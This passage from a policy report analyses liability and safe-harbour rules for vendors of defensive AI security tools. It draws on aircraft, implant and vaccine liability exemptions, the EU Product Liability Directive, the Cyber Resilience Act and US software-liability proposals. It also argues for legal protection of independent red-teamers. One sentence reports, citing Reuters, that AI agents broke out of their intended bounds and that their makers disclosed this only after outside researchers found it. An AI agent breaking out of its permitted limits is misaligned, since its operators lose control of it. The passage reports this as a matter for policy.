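A presidential memorandum can direct how federal agencies use their discretion, but it can't stop a customer, a patient or a state attorney general from suing. In the calculation above, the memorandum would at best remove the $2 million fine and leave the $5 million in claims, so a vendor with a 20% chance of discovery would still do better to stay silent. The relief could matter much more to a bank or another company whose main worry is a federal regulator.

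The descriptions also differ on who would qualify. Reuters referred to infrastructure operators, Emergent to AI companies, and the Korean account to individuals and companies in general. A vendor of defensive AI could be any of these or none, particularly if its tool runs on a model that another company built. When such a tool fails at a hospital, the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer each know part of what went wrong. If only one of them gets relief, the others have a reason to ask it not to report.

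One strength of the plan is that the company remains responsible for cleanup, much as the EPA requires companies to correct violations, so reporting an incident doesn't shift the cost to the victims. However, the accounts mention no deadline for reporting or repair, and no exclusion for repeat offenders or serious harm. Agencies could add these conditions when they revise their policies. Otherwise, the terms for relief will be looser than those of the Audit Policy, which was also backed by inspections. Federal officials test some models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, and no agency appears to inspect AI companies routinely for unreported incidents.

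Congress has already written a narrower protection. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many operators to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours. Nobody can use the report as evidence in court or obtain it through discovery, and regulators can't base enforcement on information they got only from it. The operator remains liable for the breach, and victims can use its other records to prove the same facts. The reporting duty begins only when the cybersecurity agency's final rule takes effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline to issue it.

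Protection for reporting an incident suits defensive AI better than limits on liability for the incident itself. It removes the added legal risk of having written an honest account, which breach lawyers are trying to avoid, without weakening the vendor's reasons to test. The effect might still be modest, because a report can alert people who would not otherwise have thought of suing.

### Protecting outsiders who look for faults

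Several AI companies disclosed their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters. Researchers who test other people's systems face legal risks, including claims under hacking law, copyright law and the vendor's terms of service.

In February 2017, CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, to stop it from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software. CrowdStrike argued that NSS had obtained and tested the software in breach of its terms. A federal judge refused to block publication, and the companies settled in 2019. NSS then conceded that its results were inaccurate because it had not configured Falcon properly and had left prevention features switched off. Buyers of defensive tools need outside tests, but a bad test can mislead them, so a sensible rule would give the vendor time to check the findings before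 publication.

Governments have had good results from letting outsiders test their systems. In 2016 the US Defense Department let about 1,400 registered hackers attack some of its public websites and promised them legal protection if they followed its rules. They found 138 valid flaws at a total cost of about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 each. In 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian agencies to publish policies promising not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

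AI companies have been slower to make such promises. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that companies' terms of service could discourage independent testing of their models, because a researcher who provoked bad behaviour might lose access or face legal action. They asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research and a technical commitment to protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

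The technical commitment matters because government protection does not secure access. The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research does not oblige any vendor to sell its tool to a critic. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for people testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour, largely because copyright law was not their main obstacle.

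Protection for outside testers differs from every other safe harbour described so far because the vendor makes concessions but gets no relief from liability in return. It has to tolerate tests it did not design. Once a researcher reports a fault to the vendor, it can no longer claim ignorance, so a customer later harmed by that fault has a stronger case for negligence.

Outside testing also raises the expected cost of staying silent. In the earlier calculation, waiving the fine was not enough to make the vendor report its fault, because the chance of discovery was only 20%. If outside testers raised that chance to 75%, staying silent would cost $5.25 million on average, while reporting would cost $5 million. The same waiver would then give the vendor a reason to report, just as state immunity and frequent inspections both encouraged factories to report.

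Testing defensive agents requires tighter rules than testing ordinary software. A researcher who feeds false alarms to an agent guarding a working hospital might cause it to disconnect real machines. Legal protection for researchers should therefore depend on testing a separate copy, and the law could reasonably require vendors to supply one as a condition of their own safe harbour.

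## Product liability exemptions for aircraft, implants and vaccines

Congress has exempted some physical products from lawsuits, including older small aircraft, the raw materials in medical implants, and childhood vaccines. Economists have had decades to measure the results. Before each of these three exemptions, companies had left the market and blamed lawsuits, and supporters of a liability shield fear the same will happen with defensive AI.

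### Small aircraft after 18 years

General aviation is civil flying other than by airlines, much of it in small private planes. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 of these aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. A small plane can fly for half a century, so a company like Cessna could face a lawsuit over one it built in the 1940s. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and its competitor Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

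The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against the manufacturer of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft is 18 years old. Installing a replacement part starts a new 18-year period for that part. The manufacturer stays liable if it hid relevant information from the FAA, and people who were not on board can still sue.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites a government report that lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna went back to making small piston planes, and a reorganised Piper returned in 1995. But production never came close to the 1978 level, which suggests that lawsuits were only part of the industry's problem. Recession, fuel prices and a glut of durable used planes had also hurt sales.

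The effect on safety is harder to measure because an exemption can change the behaviour of both manufacturers and owners. A manufacturer that no longer fears lawsuits might build worse planes, while an owner who can no longer sue might fly more carefully. Helland and Tabarrok isolated the owners' response by using the age limit. Planes of the same model share a design, and the manufacturer made its safety decisions long before a plane turns 18. At that age the owner loses the right to sue, but the plane itself stays much the same.

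Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry for 1982 to 2003 and matched it to accident records. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act, allowing for each plane's model, year of manufacture and gradual aging. The chance of an accident fell from about 0.74% a year to 0.66%, a drop of 11%. Planes that turned 18 between 1995 and 2003 showed almost the same drop. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, the effect disappeared. The published version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), puts the reduction at 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution.

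Owners retired more of their old planes, and pilots flew less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. Helland and Tabarrok had to study seat belts and inspections through accident records, which overrepresent careless pilots, so they looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which are closer to random. In those accidents, pilots without the right to sue were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year. The overall share of precautions they took rose by about 10%.

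The simplest explanation is that these owners now had to bear the cost of an accident themselves. Pilots always had a strong reason to avoid a fatal crash, and the 2008 draft found that only minor accidents fell. That finding casts doubt on the draft's estimate that the Act prevented about 58 deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on their breakdown by severity, because accidents are rare and each type is rarer still. Owners may also have become less likely to report minor accidents once they could no longer sue over them.

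The study's main limitation for defensive AI is that it deliberately holds the manufacturer's care constant. It shows that customers became more careful, but it doesn't show that manufacturers did, and it can't show how the Act affected the design of new planes. The effect on design was probably modest, because manufacturers are still liable for a new plane's first 18 years. If a design flaw caused the same amount of harm in each year of a 40-year life, and the manufacturer discounted future costs at 5% a year, the first 18 years would account for about 68% of its total discounted liability.

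A vendor of defensive AI has far more control over its product after the sale than Cessna does, because it can update the product every week. Its customers have less control than pilots do, because a hospital can limit an agent's permissions but can't see the flaws the agent misses. The Act is a better precedent for software that the vendor no longer supports. If a vendor retires a version with plenty of warning and offers a replacement, a hospital that keeps running the old version is in much the same position as the owner of a 30-year-old plane.

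There is also evidence that heavy liability can make an industry's products less safe. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) studies the period before the Act, when manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% in ten years. It estimates that this cut sales of new planes by 90% and left pilots flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The estimates are this large only if liability caused most of the collapse in sales, and the weak recovery after 1994 casts some doubt on that. The mechanism is still relevant to defensive AI, because a hospital that can't buy a new tool will keep using an old one or go without.

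### Implants and their five cents' worth of plastic

Lawsuits damaged the implant industry mostly by frightening its suppliers. Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s, and each of its implants contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients and their spouses then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont in more than 40 states, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost the company over $40 million, compared with total revenue of a few thousand dollars from jaw implants.

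Silicone suppliers faced a similar wave of lawsuits over breast implants. Other chemical companies decided that implants, which brought in only a tiny fraction of their revenue, weren't worth the risk of being sued. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The makers of pacemakers and heart valves, who had nothing to do with Vitek, had to stockpile materials and search for replacements.

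To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 technical categories. They classified a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents were for implants, and compared these categories with the rest before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap grew each year as more suppliers withdrew. Polymer patents did not fall, even at DuPont, because the chemical companies had many other customers. In the published version, Galasso and Luo (2022) describe the effect on implants as large and the effect on polymers as insignificant.

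Galasso and Luo tried to rule out the possibility that patients and surgeons had lost confidence in implants after the scandals. They left out jaw and breast implants, and found that the number of implant operations did not drop. They also found that American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. These checks make the supply explanation convincing, although some loss of confidence remains possible.

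It is harder to say whether patients were worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits to patients, hospitals and manufacturers. This does not fully account for the harm that some of those devices would have done, and Vitek's implants had passed FDA review too. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medical products.)

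Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets a supplier of raw materials or components leave an implant lawsuit early if it didn't make or sell the implant and its material met the agreed specifications. The implant's manufacturer remains liable, and in some cases a court can bring a supplier back after the judgment if the supplier's negligence contributed to the harm. By 2016 suppliers had used the Act five times and won each time.

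Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the Act. The timing is consistent with the Act having helped, but the evidence is weaker than for the decline, since the change is significant only at the 10% level. Implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered them insurance and promises to cover their legal costs, which may also have contributed. Patenting never rose above its earlier level, so the missing work was probably lost rather than postponed.

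DuPont's record in court suggests that the law already protected suppliers, and that the Act mainly spared them the legal costs of proving it. This kind of protection does little to weaken incentives, because the supplier had almost no influence over how a jaw implant failed.

### Does AI have a DuPont?

Galasso and Luo expect liability to chill innovation in this way when a few large companies with many other markets supply an essential input, the firms that build on it are often small and may go bankrupt if they lose a lawsuit, and the risk is too uncertain for the parties to insure against or divide by contract. They name AI and robotics as fields where the problem could emerge.

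Defensive AI meets some of these conditions. Many security start-ups depend on a general-purpose model from a much larger developer, and a patient whose hospital was breached might sue that developer if the start-up had gone bankrupt. But the developers have been moving into security. Google sells CodeMender, and Anthropic gave security partners early access to Mythos. A developer also charges for each use of its model, so it can raise its price to cover legal risk much more easily than a company selling five cents' worth of plastic.

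The developer also has far more influence over the final product than DuPont did. DuPont's polymer stayed the same after delivery, but a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight, and the model makes most of the decisions that could hurt someone. If the 1998 Act's rules applied, a developer that helped the vendor adapt or test the model would have trouble claiming to be only a supplier. A broad exemption for developers would also worsen the problem in Laufer and colleagues' model, in which the developer leaves safety to the company that builds on its work.

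A supplier shield would suit other contributors better. Volunteers maintain many of the free software libraries that security tools rely on, often without knowing which products use their code. Their position is closer to DuPont's than any AI developer's is. A company that only rents out computers to run the tool also has a reasonable claim to a shield, though it can usually protect itself by contract.

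### Vaccines and the levy

In the early 1980s, growing numbers of American parents sued vaccine manufacturers. Most of the lawsuits concerned the whooping cough component of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine (DTP), which parents blamed for seizures and brain damage. Later research has not supported the link with permanent brain damage. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1986 only two companies still made DTP for the American market, and the polio and measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccines each had only one manufacturer.

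Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the compensation programme it created opened in October 1988. A family that believes a vaccine injured a child must apply to the programme before it can sue the manufacturer. Special masters, who are officials of a federal court, decide the claim. A table lists the recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If the child's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family must prove that the vaccine caused the injury.

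Families that win their claims receive medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death. The programme pays lawyers for most losing claims as well, so poorer families can apply. A family that rejects the decision can still sue, but it can't argue that the manufacturer should have warned it directly. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Act also bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Families can still sue over manufacturing errors.

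A levy on each dose pays for this. It was originally $4.56 for DTP, which had attracted most of the lawsuits, and $0.06 for a similar vaccine without the whooping cough component. Congress later replaced these rates with a flat $0.75 for each disease that a vaccine prevents.

The programme delivers compensation cheaply. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports that it paid 2,355 successful claims between 1989 and 2009, with an average award of about $1 million. Lawyers received about six cents for every dollar paid to families, although this excludes the cost of running the programme. In an earlier study, the economist Richard Manning estimated that manufacturers had spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a victim.

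### Cheaper vaccines, but were they as safe?

The DTP vaccine and the version without the whooping cough component cost almost the same in 1975. By 1986 the difference was $14.58 in 2008 dollars, and liability made up about 96% of DTP's price. Philipson and colleagues found that DTP's price, excluding the levy, fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. The prices of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which also carried a high levy, fell by 22% to 31%. The prices of two vaccines with little liability risk stayed the same or rose. One manufacturer told the trade publication Pink Sheet that DTP cost 13% less than in 1986 even with the levy, and that lawsuits against DTP suppliers had dropped from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989.

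Kim and colleagues used a formal statistical comparison and found no clear effect on prices or on the number of clinical trials. They found that the Act raised production by about 4 million doses a year for each affected type of vaccine. But their comparison group includes separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, which the programme also covered, with a levy of $4.44 a dose. This probably hides part of the Act's effect, so I would trust the plain price figures more.

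The same study found that production rose much more when Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay for flu and hepatitis B vaccines. Output rose by as much as 20 million doses a year for each affected type, and manufacturers ran about three more clinical trials. The two policies are not fully comparable, because demand for childhood vaccines had little room to rise when states already required them for school, while many older people had not been getting a flu shot. Still, a government that wants more hospitals to use defensive AI should consider paying for it before limiting anyone's liability.

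Philipson and colleagues also looked for signs that vaccines had become more dangerous. They compared reports of possible reactions to five vaccines that predated the programme and eight that came later, using a federal system that has collected such reports since 1990. The older group had 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer group had 9.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

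This evidence is fairly weak because anyone can file a report, nobody confirms that the vaccine was responsible, and vaccines for different diseases cause different reactions. The researchers also estimated doses from the number of children of the right age. Their list covers only the vaccines that officials recommended at the time of the study, so it leaves out RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that went on sale in 1998. Its manufacturer withdrew it the next year after the reporting system received a cluster of reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants.

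The RotaShield vaccine reached the market under the programme despite being dangerous, but officials found the danger within about a year without a lawsuit. The 1986 Act made the danger easier to find by requiring doctors and manufacturers to report certain reactions. The state laws that reward companies for their security programmes have no comparable requirement.

Philipson and colleagues argue that removing liability is harmless if the regulator already demands more safety than lawsuits would produce. They point out that drug companies seldom run more trials than the FDA requires, which suggests that the FDA's standard determines how much testing companies do. The argument covers only what the regulator oversees, and they would keep liability for fraud and for anything outside the FDA's authority.

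In an emergency, manufacturers get much broader protection. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can declare an emergency and give companies immunity from nearly all claims over covered vaccines, drugs and devices. The main exception is death or serious injury from wilful misconduct. Victims may apply to a separate fund, but it does little to replace lawsuits. They normally have only a year to apply, and the fund pays nothing for pain and suffering or legal fees. By 2025 it had received more than 10,000 claims over COVID-19 products and had paid only a few dozen.

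### When liability encourages innovation

Liability can encourage new products as well as hold them back. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They found that where liability costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs spent more on research and introduced more new products. Where liability costs were very high, the effect was negative. For the average company, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%.

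Viscusi's later essay *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* took a gloomier view of the same results. He emphasised that extreme liability shuts down innovation, and cited a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked limits on lawsuits to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. He also acknowledged that cause and effect are hard to separate. Companies that do a lot of research sell more novel products, which may attract more lawsuits, so research could be driving liability rather than the reverse.

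Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, had a better way to identify the cause. Many American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering, mostly in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals. They compared medical device patents across states between 1985 and 2005 and found about 14% fewer where a cap was in force. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they suggest that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely, so a cap that reduces this fear also reduces demand for safer devices. The study is weakened by matching patents to the inventor's home state, since device makers sell across the country.

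This study is the most relevant one to the laws that protect hospitals and banks after a breach. Deployers that fear lawsuits buy defensive AI tools to avoid them. If a state protects a hospital, the hospital has less reason to buy such a tool, which agrees with the earlier calculation that Ohio's defence lowers what a hospital would pay for a better tool. A law like Ohio's could prevent this drop in demand by making the use of good defensive tools one of the conditions for protection.

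*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examines companies that face lawsuits directly. It finds that after litigation over a type of medical device, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. Their other products were unaffected, and they did not patent less. Lawsuits therefore appear to delay or stop particular products more than they discourage research.

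The results fit together reasonably well if we consider how large the liability was. Liability came to dominate the price of DTP and cost DuPont thousands of times what it had earned from jaw implants. Defensive AI vendors face far less. CrowdStrike's expenses from its 2024 outage were a little over 1% of its revenue in a recent quarter, and most vendors would owe only a small share of the harm from an ordinary mistake. If Viscusi and Moore's pattern holds for software, vendors are probably at the low end of liability, where more of it would lead to more research. However, a huge claim for gross negligence could be as ruinous to a small vendor as the DTP lawsuits.

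### What came with each exemption

Congress did not simply remove liability for these products. Other safeguards remained in place, and Congress added some of them in the same law. Defensive AI has few of them in the United States:

| Safeguard | Older small aircraft | Implant materials | Childhood vaccines | Defensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The FAA certifies the design | The FDA reviews most implants | The FDA licenses the vaccine and inspects the factory | None required |
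| Compensation for victims | Mostly the owner's insurance | The implant's manufacturer | A fund that the levy pays for | Usually limited by contract |
| Information about faults | Federal investigators publish accident reports | Manufacturers must report serious injuries | Doctors and manufacturers must report certain reactions | Mostly up to the vendor |
| Remaining lawsuits | Younger planes, people on the ground, information hidden from the FAA | The manufacturer, and suppliers whose materials missed the specification | Manufacturing errors, after a claim to the fund | Whatever contract and tort law allow |
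| Signs that companies were leaving | Cessna stopped making small piston planes | Most surveyed suppliers refused to sell | One or two manufacturers left for each major vaccine | None so far |

What matters most is that defensive AI does not need approval before it is sold, and review under the SAFETY Act is voluntary. Philipson and colleagues' argument works for vaccines because the FDA would stop a manufacturer from selling an untested product even if nobody could sue. A vaccine-style exemption for defensive AI would therefore be close to the unconditional shield in the economic model, which cut the vendor's testing budget to zero.

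Customers' lack of information is nearly as serious a problem. Pilots could respond to the aircraft exemption because they knew the risks of flying well, and Helland and Tabarrok warn that customers in other markets might not react the same way. A hospital can't take extra care over a weakness it doesn't know about. Before granting any exemption, Congress could require vendors to report serious failures to a public database, as it did for vaccine reactions.

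### Could a levy pay for failures of defensive AI?

A vaccine-style fund would appeal to victims outside the contract, such as patients and clinics, who now have little chance of compensation. The vaccine programme's injury table presumes that a vaccine caused a listed reaction if the reaction appears within a set time. A similar table would suit some failures of defensive AI. If a hospital's machines crash within an hour of an update, for example, the fund could presume that the update caused the crash. Missed attacks would be much harder to cover this way, because every tool misses some and the hospital may have ignored warnings or left other systems unpatched.

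The size of the losses is another problem. Vaccine injuries happen one at a time, and the programme paid about $2.4 billion in its first two decades. The CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion in a few days. A fund for defensive AI would need to cap its payments or buy insurance against an event of that size. It could also limit coverage to bodily injury and losses to small organisations, since large companies can buy their own insurance.

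A flat levy would also remove the vendor's reason to test. In the economic model, a failure causes $100 million of harm across 100 customers. If a fund paid for all of it and nobody could sue, the vendor would stop testing and its tool would have a 20% chance of failing. The fund would then need $20 million to cover the expected harm, or $200,000 per customer. If the levy instead depended on how likely the vendor's own tool was to fail, the vendor would spend $3.58 million on testing, which would reduce the chance of failure to 4.4% and the levy to about $44,000 per customer.

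The original vaccine rates varied in a similar way, but by vaccine type rather than by manufacturer, so a company could not lower its own levy by making a safer DTP vaccine. FDA oversight made up for that. For defensive AI, the fund's managers would have to set a rate for each vendor. They could base it on how many planted flaws the tool misses, whether the vendor releases updates in stages, and how often its past updates caused crashes. They would need access to the vendor's records, which the vendor would have to grant as a condition of protection from lawsuits. If the fund published its rates, hospitals could see which tools its managers expected to fail least often.

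## Software liability in the European Union and the American plan for a safe harbour

Congress exempted makers of aircraft, implants and vaccines from liability after lawsuits had cost them heavily. Software makers have rarely paid for the harm their products cause, so lawmakers who wanted safer software had to create liability before they could offer exemptions from it. The European Union (EU) has created that liability in a law that applies from December 9, 2026. The Biden administration proposed similar liability in 2023, with a safe harbour for careful developers, but left office without sending Congress a bill.

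### Strict liability for software in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 that left it uncertain whether software was a product. Under the EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defect even if it took every care. The preamble, in the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that cloud tools are also products and that AI system providers are manufacturers. The old rules still cover a tool first sold before December 9, probably until an update changes it so much that it becomes a new product.

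A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale, which security rules apply to it, and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The directive's preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example of a preventive product, and a security tool that misses an attack fails in much the same way. But people don't expect a security tool to stop every attack, so courts will have to decide how many missed attacks make one defective.

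The directive removes two obstacles that plaintiffs face in the United States. A vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and a criminal's part in the harm does not reduce the vendor's liability. EU countries also cannot cap these claims, so none could offer a vendor the kind of limit that the SAFETY Act provides.

Each country must write the directive into its own law, and many have been slow. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

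### Proving that an AI tool was defective

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to hand over relevant evidence after the victim has presented a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
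- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

In the last situation, the court can also presume that the defect caused the damage. According to the preamble, a victim does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to benefit. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence, which gives it a reason to keep good test records and logs.

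This could change lawyers' advice after an incident. In Europe, a vendor that followed the American habit of avoiding written reports would find it hard to rebut a presumption, and a court could order it to compile a new document from the evidence it had. Reed Smith also warns that many EU countries do not protect in-house lawyers' communications from disclosure.

### Defences and exemptions

A vendor escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge that anyone could obtain, not what the vendor knew, so a vendor gains nothing by not looking for defects. AI probably narrows this defence, because a vendor would struggle to argue that a defect was undiscoverable if a model on general sale could have found it in a few hours.

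A vendor can also lose the defence after the sale. The directive's preamble applies the test to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which includes any time it can still send updates. Suppose a vendor sells a tool in 2027, a researcher publishes a new way to hijack such tools in 2028, and a criminal uses it against a customer in 2029. The vendor probably could not rely on what people knew in 2027, although there is some room for argument because the directive's main text mentions the date of sale as well as the period of control. Countries may also withdraw the defence, and Finland is keeping its long-standing exclusion.

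Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. A software vendor cannot use this defence if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The directive does not require vendors to issue updates, but a vendor that does not fix a dangerous flaw must pay for the covered harm that results. If the victim carelessly ignored an available update, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

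In the European Union, following a security standard is not a defence, and complying with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. This is the main difference from the American state laws that reward companies for having a recognised security programme.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging nothing is not enough to qualify, because a company that gives away a security tool in return for personal data is usually acting commercially. If a vendor builds a volunteer's library into its product and the library fails, only the vendor is liable. This is close to the supplier shield that would suit volunteers in the United States. Small software companies get narrower protection. A larger manufacturer that uses their code can agree not to seek reimbursement from them, but the victim can still sue either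 company.

The developer of a general-purpose model inside a defensive tool could also be jointly liable, as the maker of a defective component. The developer would not be liable if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. The directive therefore gives both companies a reason to invest in safety, unlike a standard that binds only the vendor.

### Two faulty patches

Suppose a consumer buys an AI security tool for her laptop in 2027, and the tool installs a patch that corrupts the drive. The vendor's patch also takes down a private hospital for two days. The hospital's losses are the same as in the first example of this report, but in euros, and its contract again caps the vendor's liability at €300,000.

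| Victim | Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | €700 to restore family photos | Yes, unless she could restore them free from a backup |
| Consumer | €300 to restore the accounts of her freelance business | No, because she uses the data for work |
| Consumer | €200 to repair the laptop, which she also uses for work | Yes, unless the laptop's manufacturer installed the tool |
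| Hospital | €9 million in lost revenue and recovery costs | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| Clinics that rely on the hospital's systems | €2 million in lost revenue | No, for the same reason |
| Patient | €1 million for an injury | Yes |

The directive excludes data that has any professional use, but it excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. If the patch had exposed the photos to a thief instead of destroying them, the consumer would have no claim under the directive and would need to rely on data protection law. Her country's law determines whether she can recover anything for the distress of losing the photos.

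The consumer can claim €900 of her €1,200 loss, but few people would go to court for that. If the patch caused the same loss to 50,000 customers and 2% of them sued, the vendor would pay €0.9 million, or 1.5% of the total harm. If a consumer organisation won compensation for all of them in a single action, the vendor would pay €45 million, or 75%. EU law allows such actions, so how often consumer organisations bring them could matter more to vendors than any of the defences.

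The hospital recovers its €300,000 under the contract, if national contract law upholds the cap. The patient no longer has to prove negligence, so the assumed chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. The vendor's expected payment rises from about 7% of the €12 million loss to 10%, or €1.2 million. In the economic model, that rise in baseline liability leads to slightly more testing and cuts the failure rate from about 13% to 11.5%. The directive is therefore a large change for consumer security products but a small one for tools sold to businesses.

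### The Cyber Resilience Act

The directive applies after harm has occurred, while the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in October 2024, sets duties for vendors of software and connected devices before and after a sale. Vendors must assess security risks, sell no product with a known exploitable flaw, test their products' security regularly and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. An outside body must assess firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions, but antivirus makers can assess their own products if they follow approved European standards. For defensive tools, these assessments are the closest equivalent to the review that a vaccine goes through before sale. A service that runs entirely in the cloud may fall outside the Act, although the directive covers it.

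Vendors must also report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later, and they must tell affected users. Under the Act, reporting does not in itself increase a vendor's liability. If a tool missed an attack but had no security flaw of its own, the vendor would probably not have to report the miss, so the failure that customers find hardest to see could stay hidden.

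Under the Act as adopted, the reporting duties start on September 11, 2026 and also cover products already on the market. Most other duties, including testing, start on December 11, 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The two laws reinforce each other. Once the testing duties apply, a vendor that breaches one may face a presumption that its product was defective, but meeting all of them does not rule out liability. This is close to the combination of regulation and liability that Shavell recommended. For harm to businesses, though, European vendors will mostly face only the testing duties and whatever liability their contracts allow.

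### The American plan of 2023

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a law that would make software makers liable for insecure products. The law would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming liability in their contracts. A safe harbour, based initially on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, would have protected companies that developed and maintained their software securely. The administration did not want to place liability on users or on open-source developers whose work ended up in commercial products.

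The American plan would have helped different victims than the European directive does. Jim Dempsey of Stanford University, who wrote one of the most detailed proposals for carrying out the plan, focused mainly on lawsuits between businesses, because business users bear most of the losses from insecure software. The directive does not cover business victims.

The plan also fits the economic model better than most safe harbours do. If Congress had raised liability and offered protection from it in the same law, the protection could have been valuable enough for vendors to try to earn it.

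### Judging the product or the process

Lawyers disagreed about what should earn that protection. Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham University argued that product liability is a better basis for the law than negligence, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023). Courts would judge the product, and a vendor would be liable if the design was unsafe and it could reasonably have chosen a safer one. Neither a record of diligence nor compliance with industry standards would guarantee protection, so their position is close to the European approach.

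Dempsey liked the focus on the product but thought that case-by-case trials would take decades to produce clear rules. Juries only decide whether a product is unreasonably dangerous, which tells developers little about what to change. In his interview with Stephanie Pell (Pell and Dempsey, 2024, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*), he proposed a floor of perhaps a few dozen well-known mistakes, such as default passwords, drawn from the 934 types of software weakness that the research organisation MITRE had catalogued. A vendor would be almost automatically liable for harm from a listed mistake. Courts would judge other flaws by the design-defect test, but a vendor with a sound development process would not be liable for flaws that were hard to detect.

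*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) also combines a list of worst practices that would bring automatic liability with a list of best practices that would bring immunity. The immunity would cover only the parts of the software that followed the relevant practice. A vendor that encrypted its data properly but left a fixed password in its code would be immune from claims about the encryption but liable for the password.

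| Question | Sharma and Zipursky | Dempsey | Bambauer and Teplinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the vendor liable? | An unsafe design, where a reasonable alternative existed | A listed mistake, or an unsafe design | A listed worst practice, or a lack of reasonable care |
| What protects it? | Nothing automatic | A sound development process, but only for flaws that are hard to detect | Listed best practices, for the parts of the software they cover |
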